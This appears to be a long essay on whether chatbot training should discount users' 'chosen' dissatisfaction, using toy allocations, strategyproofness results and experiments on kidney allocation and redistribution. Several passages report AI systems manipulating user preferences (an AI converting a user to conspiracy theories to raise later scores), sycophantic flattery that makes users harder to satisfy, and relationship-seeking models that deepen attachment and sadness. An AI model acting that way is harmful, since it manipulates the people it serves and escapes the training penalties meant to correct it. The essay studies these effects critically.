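A responsibility filter cannot correct this and might make it worse. If users learn that complaints about certain subjects have no effect, some will stop complaining, and the developer may mistake their silence for satisfaction.

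### How often a flag would be wrong

Suppose 10% of complaints come from chosen dissatisfaction, and a classifier correctly identifies 80% of complaints of each kind. These figures are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured either one. Out of 1,000 complaints, the classifier would correctly flag 80 of the 100 that come from chosen dissatisfaction and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. So 180 of the 260 flagged complaints, or 69%, would come from dissatisfaction that people didn't choose.

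Carey and Wu list this share, called the "false discovery rate", among the standard statistical measures. The rate depends heavily on how common chosen dissatisfaction is.

| Share of complaints that are chosen | Flags that are wrong if the classifier is 80% right | Flags that are wrong if it is 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
| 30% | 37% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |

If chosen dissatisfaction is rare, even a very good classifier will often discount the wrong people. The developer would struggle to tell which row of the table applies, because measuring either the share of dissatisfaction that is chosen or the classifier's accuracy requires a sample of complaints whose origins are already known.

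The harm each mistake does matters as well as how often it happens. If Cal's need is unchosen, wrongly discounting it gives Cal four units instead of eight and lowers Cal's satisfaction from 2 to 1. If the need is entirely chosen, wrongly compensating Cal lowers Ann's and Ben's satisfaction from 4 to 2 each.

Suppose the classifier from the illustration flags Cal. A discount would have a 69% chance of wrongly taking one point from Cal, for an average loss of about 0.7. Leaving out the discount would have a 31% chance of wrongly taking two points each from Ann and Ben, for an average loss of about 1.2. If every point counts the same, the developer should discount Cal's need even though the flag is more likely to be wrong than right.

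That conclusion reverses if a point for Cal counts for more than about 1.8 points for Ann or Ben. A developer who chose maxmin, or even $p = -1$, has already decided that gains for the worst-off count for much more than that. The same developer would be inconsistent to count all points equally when deciding whether to trust the classifier. On these figures, a flag is too weak as evidence for an egalitarian developer to impose a complete discount.

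### Discounting in part

A developer who is unsure could compromise by giving Cal between four and eight units. The table shows how much people would lose under each division if it turned out to be unfair to them.

| Units to Ann, Ben, Cal | Cal's loss if the need is unchosen | Ann's and Ben's loss each if it is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3.3, 3.3, 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
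| 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 |

If Cal gets about 5.3 units, nobody loses more than two thirds of a point, whichever possibility is true. That is useful to a developer who has no idea how likely each possibility is and wants to avoid a large injustice to anyone.

But a compromise does not reduce the average loss. Each unit moved from Cal to Ann and Ben changes both possible losses at a constant rate, so the average loss is lowest with either a complete discount or none. A partial discount is better on average only if large losses are disproportionately bad, so that one person losing a whole point is worse than two people losing half a point each.

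If the developer minimises the average squared loss instead, the best share changes gradually with the evidence. Cal would get about 6.1 units if the developer knew only that 10% of complaints are chosen, 4.9 if the classifier also flagged Cal's complaint, and 7.3 if it didn't. Even weak evidence would then affect Cal's share, so the developer would have a reason to keep collecting it and Cal would have a reason to worry about errors.

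Cohen's argument for partial discounts does not cover this kind of compromise. He thinks choice is a matter of degree, so someone who is 30% responsible for a disadvantage should bear part of it. The classifier's 31% is instead the share of flagged complaints that are chosen, in an illustration where each complaint is either wholly chosen or wholly unchosen. A 31% discount would then be too small for the people who chose their dissatisfaction and too large for everyone else. The developer would know it was wrong in every case, and could defend it only as a way to limit the error.

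## How people and AI systems would change under a filter

A filter could also change the behaviour of the people it applies to. If Cal knows that the developer discounts cultivated tastes, Cal may avoid acquiring one, or may hide how it began. The AI system's behaviour could change too, because training would reward different things.

### Why anyone would choose an expensive taste

One argument for a filter is that if a maxmin objective makes up for any taste that is hard to satisfy, people have no reason to avoid acquiring such tastes, and everyone else gets less. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, questions whether this is worth worrying about, because such a taste gives its holder less satisfaction from the same resources, so choosing one seems irrational.

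A taste for costly things is not always an expensive taste in this sense. In Kaplow's example, one person buys a good at $5 a unit and another buys a different good at $10 a unit, but each unit of the $10 good benefits its buyer twice as much. With equal money, they are equally well off. Similarly, a user who likes long reports doesn't have an expensive taste if a long report takes ten times as much effort as a short answer and gives ten times the satisfaction.

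Suppose a developer serves thousands of users, who each need one unit per point of satisfaction and get four units. Cal starts out like the others, with a satisfaction of 4, and then acquires a taste that raises Cal's need to four units per point.

| Objective | Cal's units afterwards | Cal's satisfaction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 16 | just under 4 |
| $p = -1$ | 8 | 2 |
| $p = 0$ | 4 | 1 |
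| $p = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| $p = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Maxmin with a complete filter | 4 | 1 |

Cal doesn't gain from the new taste in any row. Maxmin comes closest to what Kaplow calls fully equal welfare, under which people are indifferent between tastes because compensation cancels the loss. But maxmin comes close to cancelling the loss only in a large population. When Cal shares twelve units with only Ann and Ben, the new taste lowers everyone's satisfaction from 4 to 2. At $p = -1$ the compensation is partial, so Cal still has a reason to prefer tastes that take fewer units to satisfy. A utilitarian objective makes the new taste "doubly undesirable", in Kaplow's words, because each unit does less for Cal and Cal also gets fewer units.

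So nobody who cares only about satisfaction would cultivate a taste to capture the system. Kaplow points out that many writers on expensive tastes never consider why people would want such tastes. Dworkin did mention carelessness, whim, perversity and mistake, but set them aside by supposing that Louis was deliberately trying to make his life better.

Someone like Louis gains something that a satisfaction score leaves out. Unfiltered maxmin lets him pursue it while losing almost no satisfaction, but under a filter he would have to weigh a fall from 4 to 1. That could deter him, but it would also discourage people from learning to appreciate things they think are worth appreciating. Cohen's later view counts against discouraging them.

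A filter might also make people more careful. Kaplow compares compensation to insurance. People insured against acquiring an expensive taste by accident would not seek one out, but they might take less care to avoid it. Withdrawing the insurance helps only if people know about the change and can foresee the result of a habit. A secret discount would deter nobody, and chatbot users can rarely predict which styles the next version will handle poorly.

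The incentive is stronger for people who already have a taste. Kaplow counts a taste as chosen if people could change it and have decided to keep it, however it began. Cal would gain almost nothing by unlearning the taste under unfiltered maxmin in a large population, but doing so under a complete filter would raise Cal's satisfaction from 1 to 4.

But discouraging a taste can keep it expensive to satisfy. Kaplow notes that a taste may cost more to satisfy when many people share it, because of scarcity, or less, because of economies of scale. Economies of scale seem more likely for a chatbot, since a developer who has trained a model to write good ornate prose for one user can offer it to a million others. If a filter discouraged the first users who wanted the style, people who grew up loving it might never get it.

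The incentive argument for a filter is therefore fairly weak. Ann and Ben's complaint about unfairness does not depend on that argument. They could object to losing out because of Cal's taste even if no discount would have changed Cal's behaviour.

### Pretending to have a taste

A person is much better off pretending to have an expensive taste than acquiring one. In the three-person example, Cal gets eight units by exaggerating, which doubles his or her satisfaction, whereas really acquiring the taste would halve it.

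A filter would not remove this temptation. Although a cultivated taste would get no extra effort, anyone willing to invent a taste can also invent a parent who read aloud every evening, which would make the taste look unchosen. Cal would then still get the eight units.

People with real tastes would also have a reason to lie. Suppose Ann shares the twelve units with Cal and Eli, who have each cultivated a taste that takes four units per point. The developer uses maxmin with a complete filter and believes what people say about their pasts.

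| Who falsely says their taste was unchosen | Units to Ann, Cal, Eli | Satisfaction of Ann, Cal, Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Eli | 2, 2, 8 | 2, 0.5, 2 |
| Cal and Eli | 1.3, 5.3, 5.3 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |

Eli and Cal each do better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie, the filter has no effect. If only Eli lies, Cal ends up worse off than anyone would be without a filter.

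Different filters would encourage people to lie about different things. With the rescaling filter at $p = 0.5$, blind users would gain by saying they had chosen to be hard to satisfy. A filter based on endorsement would reward people for saying they wished their taste would go away, and Cohen's later rule would reward anyone who could argue well for ornate prose.

No rule can solve this problem if it relies on people's own word. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by lying, whatever other people report. Let $S(\theta, h)$ be the satisfaction of a person with preferences $\theta$ who reports those preferences truthfully and reports the history $h$. If one person with these preferences has the history $h$ and another has $h'$, neither may gain by telling the other's story, so

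$$S(\theta, h) \ge S(\theta, h') \quad \text{and} \quad S(\theta, h') \ge S(\theta, h).$$

A strategyproof rule that takes people's word for their histories must leave them just as satisfied whether or not they say they chose their preferences, so it does not work as a responsibility filter.

The developer would need evidence that is hard to fake, or a penalty for lying. In the original example with Ann and Ben, Cal has a satisfaction of 1 after admitting that the taste was cultivated and 2 after lying successfully. The harshest penalty the system allows is taking away Cal's whole share, which leaves Cal at 0. Lying then gives Cal more satisfaction on average unless the developer catches at least half of the lies. This penalty would also leave an honest person with nothing whenever the developer mistook them for a liar.

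### What strategyproof preference learning covers

Researchers have studied dishonest feedback in some detail since 2025, but mostly feedback from people who misstate what they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider labelers who answer comparisons as if they had a different reward function, and prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. For another method, which aims to maximize average welfare, they construct a case in which one labeler makes the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

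Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ labelers, any method that fully protects against strategic misreporting (a strategyproof method) achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

One proposed approximate solution uses medians. The algorithm estimates each labeler's reward function and its margin of error, takes the median weight on each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with those medians. Suppose three labelers put weights of 0, 1 and 5 on ornate prose. If the third claims a weight of 50, the average jumps from 2 to 17 but the median stays at 1. Under some assumptions about the available policies and the data, the possible gain from lying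 shrinks as each labeler answers more comparisons.

Exaggerated reports have little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme reports lie from the middle. This is a drawback for an egalitarian developer, because a blind user's unusually strong need for good image descriptions may be one of those extremes.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes strategyproof rules as menus. Each person's menu is a set of possible model behaviours that depends only on other people's reports, and the rule selects that person's favourite from it. One such rule holds a vote on each request the model will face and records only which answer people prefer, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. Another picks a person at random and follows their preferences. A developer could presumably vary the menu for users whose disability someone else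 has verified, but could not let Cal enlarge it by telling a story about childhood.

Limiting how much a group can gain is a less demanding aim. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap on the probability that the model gives a group's favourite answer after the group has lied. In the strictest version, the cap equals the group's share of the population, so a group of 10% could never push that probability above 10%. This would help protect Ann and Ben from capture without an inquiry into anyone's past. But the cap would apply equally to a small group of blind users.

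Payments are another option. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a standard pricing method that charges people for the loss their reports impose on others. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to settings where people compare options instead of stating exact values. Cal would pay for the loss that the taste imposes on Ann and Ben, and so would someone who had the same taste without choosing it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies how to get honest comparisons from selfish workers who give feedback repeatedly.

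*The Alignment Game* (2025) has a more optimistic result. In its model, two parties repeatedly select a system's training data, and neither can gain by misreporting what they value. The paper limits this result to "incentives over reports only".

These results cover reports of preferences but not reports of where those preferences came from. A developer who added a responsibility filter to one of these methods could not assume that the method's guarantee still held.

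### Preferences that the system has shaped

Cal's taste might also come from the chatbot itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions change in response to what an AI system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

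Relying on Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the general problem. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way and might pull him back if he changed his mind. Relying on his final preferences gives the system even more freedom to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this second option because people judge answers after reading them. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

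They also note that the influence can seem welcome if the same numbers come with a different story, such as one in which Bob is learning to enjoy exercise. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the system manipulated him or helped him.

A responsibility filter could make undesirable influence more likely. Suppose a chatbot's constant flattery makes Cal harder to please, so that Cal needs four units per point of satisfaction instead of one. Under unfiltered maxmin, the lowest satisfaction falls from 4 to 2, so training penalizes the flattery. If a complete filter attributes the new need to Cal's choices, the score stays at 4 and the penalty disappears. Mislabelling can even raise the score. If Cal's extra need comes from blindness and the filter wrongly treats it as chosen, the score rises from 2 to 4 while Cal's actual satisfaction falls to 1.

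*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to mean the process by which a system's objectives gradually become part of what its users want. A filter could then treat users as responsible for wants that came from the system.

### Evidence that chatbots change what people want

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

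Most of that gap seems to come from the human conversations. By the study's counts, about 68% of the people in the AI group preferred an AI at the start, so their preferences barely changed. In the human group, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%.

Shi and colleagues' longer study gives better evidence about AI. In it, 981 people talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics but hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. These were stated preferences, so people may not have changed whom they actually turned to.

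A product can also make people less satisfied with other things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who talked to an AI that affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral AI. The difference is small, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

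In a separate test, 54.6% of 500 people chose the affirming AI after trying it alongside a neutral one and one that challenged them. Those who chose it had only short conversations and no labels to go by, so they could hardly have foreseen the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks. On Cohen's view, that lack of information weakens their responsibility, but a crude filter might still classify any dissatisfaction that followed as chosen.

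Attachment to a chatbot can grow even as people enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overstate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

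A filter based on choice should count that sadness in full, because the researchers picked each person's version. A filter based on endorsement would depend on whether people were glad of the attachment, which is risky when a product can influence both the attachment and how people feel about it. Colburn's requirement of independent judgement would help, but the developer would have to investigate its own influence to apply it.

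### Who should pay for a taste the product created

OpenAI faced a real dispute of this kind in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. After a backlash under the hashtag #keep4o, it temporarily restored the old model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that users had put a lot of work into learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their routines around it, and that they objected to losing it without notice or choice.

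A filter might discount these complaints because the users had deliberately come to depend on the model. But they did not choose its withdrawal, just as the woman who learned to love driving did not choose the price of petrol. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that one researcher treated the attachment itself as a safety concern. Even if the researcher is right, that is a reason to help people move on, not evidence that they were responsible for becoming attached. Keswani and colleagues suggest that developers might ignore "illegitimate" changes in people's preferences. But if a developer's own product caused the change, the developer could end up ignoring people the product had harmed.

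Carroll and colleagues offer a way to separate the developer's part from the user's, by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Suppose Cal cultivated a taste that doubled the effort needed per point, and the chatbot's flattery then doubled that effort again. Without the flattery, a complete filter would have given everyone four units and left Cal with a satisfaction of 2.

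| Who bears the cost of the flattery | Units to Ann, Ben, Cal | Satisfaction of Ann, Ben, Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Cal | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1 |
| Ann, Ben and Cal | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 1.5 |
| The developer | 4, 4, 8 | 4, 4, 2 |

The last row uses sixteen units of effort instead of twelve. It seems the fairest, because Ann and Ben did nothing to cause the extra need and Cal is responsible only for the first doubling. An ordinary filter cannot produce this result, because it only divides a fixed amount of effort among users. The developer would have to add the other four units, and so has a financial interest in deciding that Cal is to blame.

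The developer could switch off the flattery for a random group of users, measure how much the flattery changes people's needs on average, and add effort to match. The developer would not have to judge each user's responsibility.

The developer could also limit in advance how far a system may shift a person's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a preference-change budget, with one limit on the total shift over a period and another on the shift in a single step. Where the developer cannot observe preferences directly, it could compare what people would choose in a fixed situation before and after they use the system. This budget would reduce the problem, but small shifts within the limits could still leave some users harder to satisfy.

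This weakens what looked like the best evidence for a filter, the record of choices people make inside the product. Cal's decision to switch on the experimental ornate style despite a warning would be much less convincing evidence if the chatbot had spent the previous month praising Cal's taste and recommending that style. Before discounting Cal's later complaints, the developer would have to check what the system did leading up to the choice.

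## Experiments in which algorithms and judges weighed people's conduct

Two earlier systems come closer to a responsibility filter than anything developers seem to have built for chatbots, because each divided something scarce partly according to what people had done. One shared out money in an online game, and the other chose who would get a kidney in a simulation. Unlike these systems, a filter would have to work out where people's preferences came from, and it would have to learn from judgments by people or AI models about which dissatisfaction is chosen. Researchers have tested how well people and AI models separate luck from choice, but never with complaints about a chatbot.

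### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide money in ways players would vote for. People played in groups of four for ten rounds at a time. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received equal amounts of two to ten coins each. Everyone decided privately how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divided it among the four players.

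The researchers took three baseline rules from political philosophy. A strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. A libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. A liberal egalitarian rule, for which Koster and colleagues cite Dworkin, holds players accountable for their actions but not for their initial advantage. If player $i$ starts with $e_i$ coins and contributes $c_i$, and $C$ is the sum of all contributions, the liberal egalitarian payout is

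$$y_i = 1.6\,C \cdot \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}.$$

What counts is the fraction of their coins that players give. Suppose one player starts with ten coins and the others with four.

| Coins at the start | Coins contributed | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
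| 4 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |

The first two players both gave everything they had, so the liberal egalitarian rule pays them the same. This resembles the compensation principle, but the two match fully only when people give everything. If a rich and a poor player each gave half, they would get the same payout, but the rich player would have kept more coins.

In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, because people who gave nothing got the same payout as everyone else. They rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the richest player did not, perhaps because giving gained that player so little. In the example, the richest player ends the round with 10.2 coins after giving everything, compared with 10 after giving nothing.

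To search for a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained networks to imitate how people had contributed in earlier games. These simulated players voted according to how much a rule had paid them relative to the coins they started with, because that had best predicted people's votes in pilot games. Another network then learned to divide the fund to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest baseline in simulation.

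New groups of people then played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted on which one to use in a final set of rounds for more money.

| Rival to the learned rule | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian, all games | 54.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian, equal starting coins | 64.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian, moderate inequality | 54.5% |
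| Liberal egalitarian, highest inequality | 47.4% |

The learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule narrowly, and its largest victory came in games where everyone started with the same number of coins, so nobody had any bad luck to make up for. In those games, dividing by $e_i$ makes no difference, and the liberal egalitarian formula reduces to the libertarian one. In the most unequal games, where compensating for luck matters most, the 47.4% is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, so a simple formula that separates choice from luck did about as well there as a trained network.

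The learned rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, since it rewarded people for the fraction they gave. It differed mainly in returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. That is harsher than refusing to subsidise someone, because a player who gave four coins out of ten would end up with little more than six, when they could have kept all ten by giving nothing.

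The harshness had a purpose in the game, because a penalty discourages people from gaining at others' expense by keeping their coins and still taking an equal share of the fund. It would not have that purpose in a training objective. As Kaplow's argument implies, nobody who cares only about satisfaction gains by acquiring an expensive taste, so there is less to deter.

Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human judgment. They trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, who started with either ten or four coins, 63.3% preferred the learned rule to the human referee. The referees gave less weight than the rule did to what players had done. They were less willing to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed a large share of their coins.

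These votes don't directly measure what players thought was just, because the rules affected their own earnings. In every unequal game, three of the four players gained from a rule that made up for a poor start. But self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. That rule paid out mainly to the poorer players, yet 57.2% of people preferred the original. The richest player soon stopped contributing under the new rule, which left less for everyone.

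Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way to develop policies, not as a plan for "AI government", and acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour majorities over minorities. Researchers have since used similar tools to design auctions and taxes as well as redistribution. Tacchetti et al. (2025) review this work in *Deep mechanism design* and describe modelling people's preferences accurately as an unsolved challenge.

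### Why choice was easy to observe in the game

The liberal egalitarian formula needs only two facts about each player, how lucky they were and how much they contributed. The software had exact records of both, because it assigned the starting coins at random and logged every coin contributed. Players therefore didn't have to describe their past and couldn't lie about it.

Even so, the fraction that people gave reflected more than their choices. In the first experiment, the player with ten coins gave less under the liberal egalitarian rule when the others were poorer. Under the strict egalitarian rule, poorer players gave a larger fraction the fewer coins they had. Players also had different options, because someone with two coins could give only nothing, half or everything. Roemer would compare players only with others who started with the same amount, which would correct for some of this.

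To use the same formula for Cal, a developer would need to know how many units per point Cal would have needed without any avoidable taste. The developer didn't assign that number, unlike the starting coins, and it doesn't appear in the record of which answers Cal preferred.

### Who gets the kidney

People who need a kidney sometimes have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Often several sets of swaps allow the same number. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to choose between them.

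The researchers began by asking 100 people to list four patient characteristics that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. They sorted the answers into categories, one of which covered aspects of health that people generally regard as controllable, such as diet and drug use. In that category, 53 people named characteristics that the policy should take into account and 5 named ones that it should not. Age had more support, at 80 to 10, but the instructions had mentioned it as an example. General health came third, at 44 to 9, and having dependents was far behind, at 18 to 5. Because people had to think of the characteristics themselves, the survey doesn't show what those who never mentioned controllable behaviour would have said about it.

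In the next stage, 289 other people chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Estimated weight |
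|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

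The weights come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose a patient with weight $p_1$ over one with weight $p_2$ is $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. The model predicts that about 70% of people choose a young light drinker whose cancer is in remission over a young heavy drinker who is otherwise healthy. Participants therefore counted heavy drinking against patients more than they counted a past cancer.

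Age mattered even more than drinking. The model predicts that about 60% would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks. People can't control their age, so the weights do not follow the luck-egalitarian pattern of compensating for what people can't control. A system that learned from these answers would penalise patients more for being old than for drinking heavily.

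Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use the weights to decide how many people should get a transplant, since nobody had compared, say, two heavy drinkers with one light drinker. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the arrangement with the highest total weight among those that reach this number.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. With or without the weights, about 61.7% of patients found a match. The ordinary algorithm matched patients with every profile at about that rate. The weighted algorithm matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured, even though the weights only broke ties.

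In a further test, the researchers kept the profiles in the same order but replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, and the results barely changed. A tie-breaker depends only on the order of the weights, so a penalty of a tenth of a percent can be as decisive as one of 90%. A developer who planned to use a responsibility discount only to break ties therefore could not make it gentler by making it smaller.

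Almost all of the effect fell on patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or a donor with type AB. Other patients had enough chances to match that the ranking made little difference. How much heavy drinking hurt a patient's chances therefore depended on blood type, which is a matter of brute luck. A filter on complaints could have a similar flaw. If it applied the same discount to two users for the same taste, only the one who also speaks a poorly served language might notice a loss.

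### Is heavy drinking a choice?

Freedman and colleagues rightly qualify their description of drinking as a "(potentially) controllable" behaviour, because the profiles specified how much a patient drank but not why. A patient might have started at fifteen in a family of heavy drinkers, inherited a tendency to addiction, or tried several times to stop. The result of Cohen's test depends on whether the patient could have avoided the habit and could have given it up, and participants had no information about either.

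People who preferred the light drinker may have been judging where the kidney would do most good rather than judging responsibility. They could have expected a heavy drinker to relapse and damage the new kidney, and that concern would apply equally to a patient who had no control over the habit. The same ambiguity affects the 53 people in the first survey, because behaviour that patients can control may also affect how long a transplant lasts.

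A later experiment removes most of this ambiguity. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares language models with human participants from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues. People read about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke but has stopped. A doctor expects B to avoid relapse and live as long as A. Even with equal prognoses, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, 3.2% chose B, and the rest wanted to decide at random.

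Most people in that study were willing to let past conduct affect who gets a life-saving resource. But human ratings of Patient B's responsibility and fault hardly changed with what B knew or could easily have found out. In one version, B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In another, B did not know, had no easy way to find out, and lived among people who mostly didn't know either. On Cohen's view, the ratings should have differed, because B had less relevant information in the second version.

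### Spectators who divide other people's pay

Economists study such judgments by having a "spectator" with nothing to gain divide earnings between two workers. Researchers vary why the workers earned different amounts to find out which inequalities spectators accept.

Experimenters usually tell the spectator how much luck was involved. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) tests MBA students this way, using a scale from 0, where performance alone decides who wins a prize, to 1, where chance alone decides. The students don't see how well anyone performed. A related model in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) describes a spectator who cares about effort but can't observe it. The more likely it is that the better worker lost, the more this spectator redistributes, up to an equal split when the outcome was pure luck.

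For example, suppose a spectator thinks the worker who made less effort deserves 20% of the money, and there is a 25% chance that the loser made more effort. Averaging the two possibilities, weighted by their odds, gives the loser 35%. A developer who is unsure whether Cal's taste was chosen could compromise similarly. But the spectator knows the odds because the experimenter set them, and nobody can tell the developer how likely it is that Cal's taste was chosen.

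Spectators also seem to have a low standard for what counts as a choice. *Choice and Personal Responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2022) reports a large experiment in which spectators accepted more inequality between two workers after "nominal and forced choices" than after brute luck. A nominal choice can even be between identical alternatives, so the worker who ends up with less could not have avoided that by choosing more wisely.

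This is a reason to doubt labels based on what users did inside a product. Suppose a chatbot asks Cal to pick one of two styles that differ only in name. Cal has no more control over the quality of the answers than someone who was never asked. If the answers are poor and Cal complains, people labelling the complaint might still hold Cal partly responsible because Cal was offered a choice.

### Effort shaped by circumstances

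Many choices are real but depend heavily on the chooser's situation. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) tested whether spectators take that into account. Andre hired online workers to find as many email addresses as they chose. A lottery set each worker's pay at either 50 or 10 cents per completed task. Workers who knew they had the high rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those who knew they had the low rate.

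Then 653 American adults acted as spectators and divided the earnings of pairs of workers, one with the high rate and one with the low. The control group learned that neither worker had known their rate until they finished, so both had faced the same incentives. The treatment group judged workers who had known their rates from the start, and the low rate had discouraged one of them. Both groups judged the same seven combinations of effort. If spectators cared why the low-paid worker had done less, the treatment group should have given that worker more than the control group did.

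Spectators did correct for the luck of the pay rate itself. Without any redistribution, the low-paid worker would have received 31.9% of the money on average, and spectators in the control group raised this to 44.1%. Spectators in the treatment group added nothing more to make up for the low rate's discouraging effect on work. The sample was large enough for Andre to rule out an increase of 0.8 percentage points or more.

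The spectators knew that the pay rate affected effort, and when Andre asked them how much, they slightly overestimated the effect. Drawing their attention to it just before they divided the money made no difference to their decisions. They did decide differently when they were certain how a worker would have responded to higher pay. In a further experiment, Andre told some spectators what their particular low-paid worker would have done at the high rate. If the worker would have worked harder, spectators on average gave that worker more.

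This matters for a filter because nobody can be certain what Cal's tastes would have been without the poetry club. If labellers behave like Andre's spectators, they will rely on what they do know, which is that Cal joined. Even if they learned that the chatbot had spent a month praising Cal's taste, and agreed that flattery encourages people to cultivate such tastes, they might still hold Cal fully responsible, since Cal might have done the same without it. Andre calls this a "burden of the doubt". It is the reverse of the benefit of the doubt that Anderson recommends in public debate.

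Even if people knew for certain what workers would have done in equal circumstances, not everyone would reward them for it. Andre estimates that 28% of people want to do so, which is close to Roemer's view. Another 40% want to reward actual effort, regardless of what shaped it. About 16% never redistribute, and 15% think the workers always deserve equal pay. A developer who pooled labels from these people would get a mixture of incompatible theories of justice, much as a single reward model mixes the tastes of different groups. If the developer took a majority vote instead, the people who correct for circumstances would usually be outvoted.

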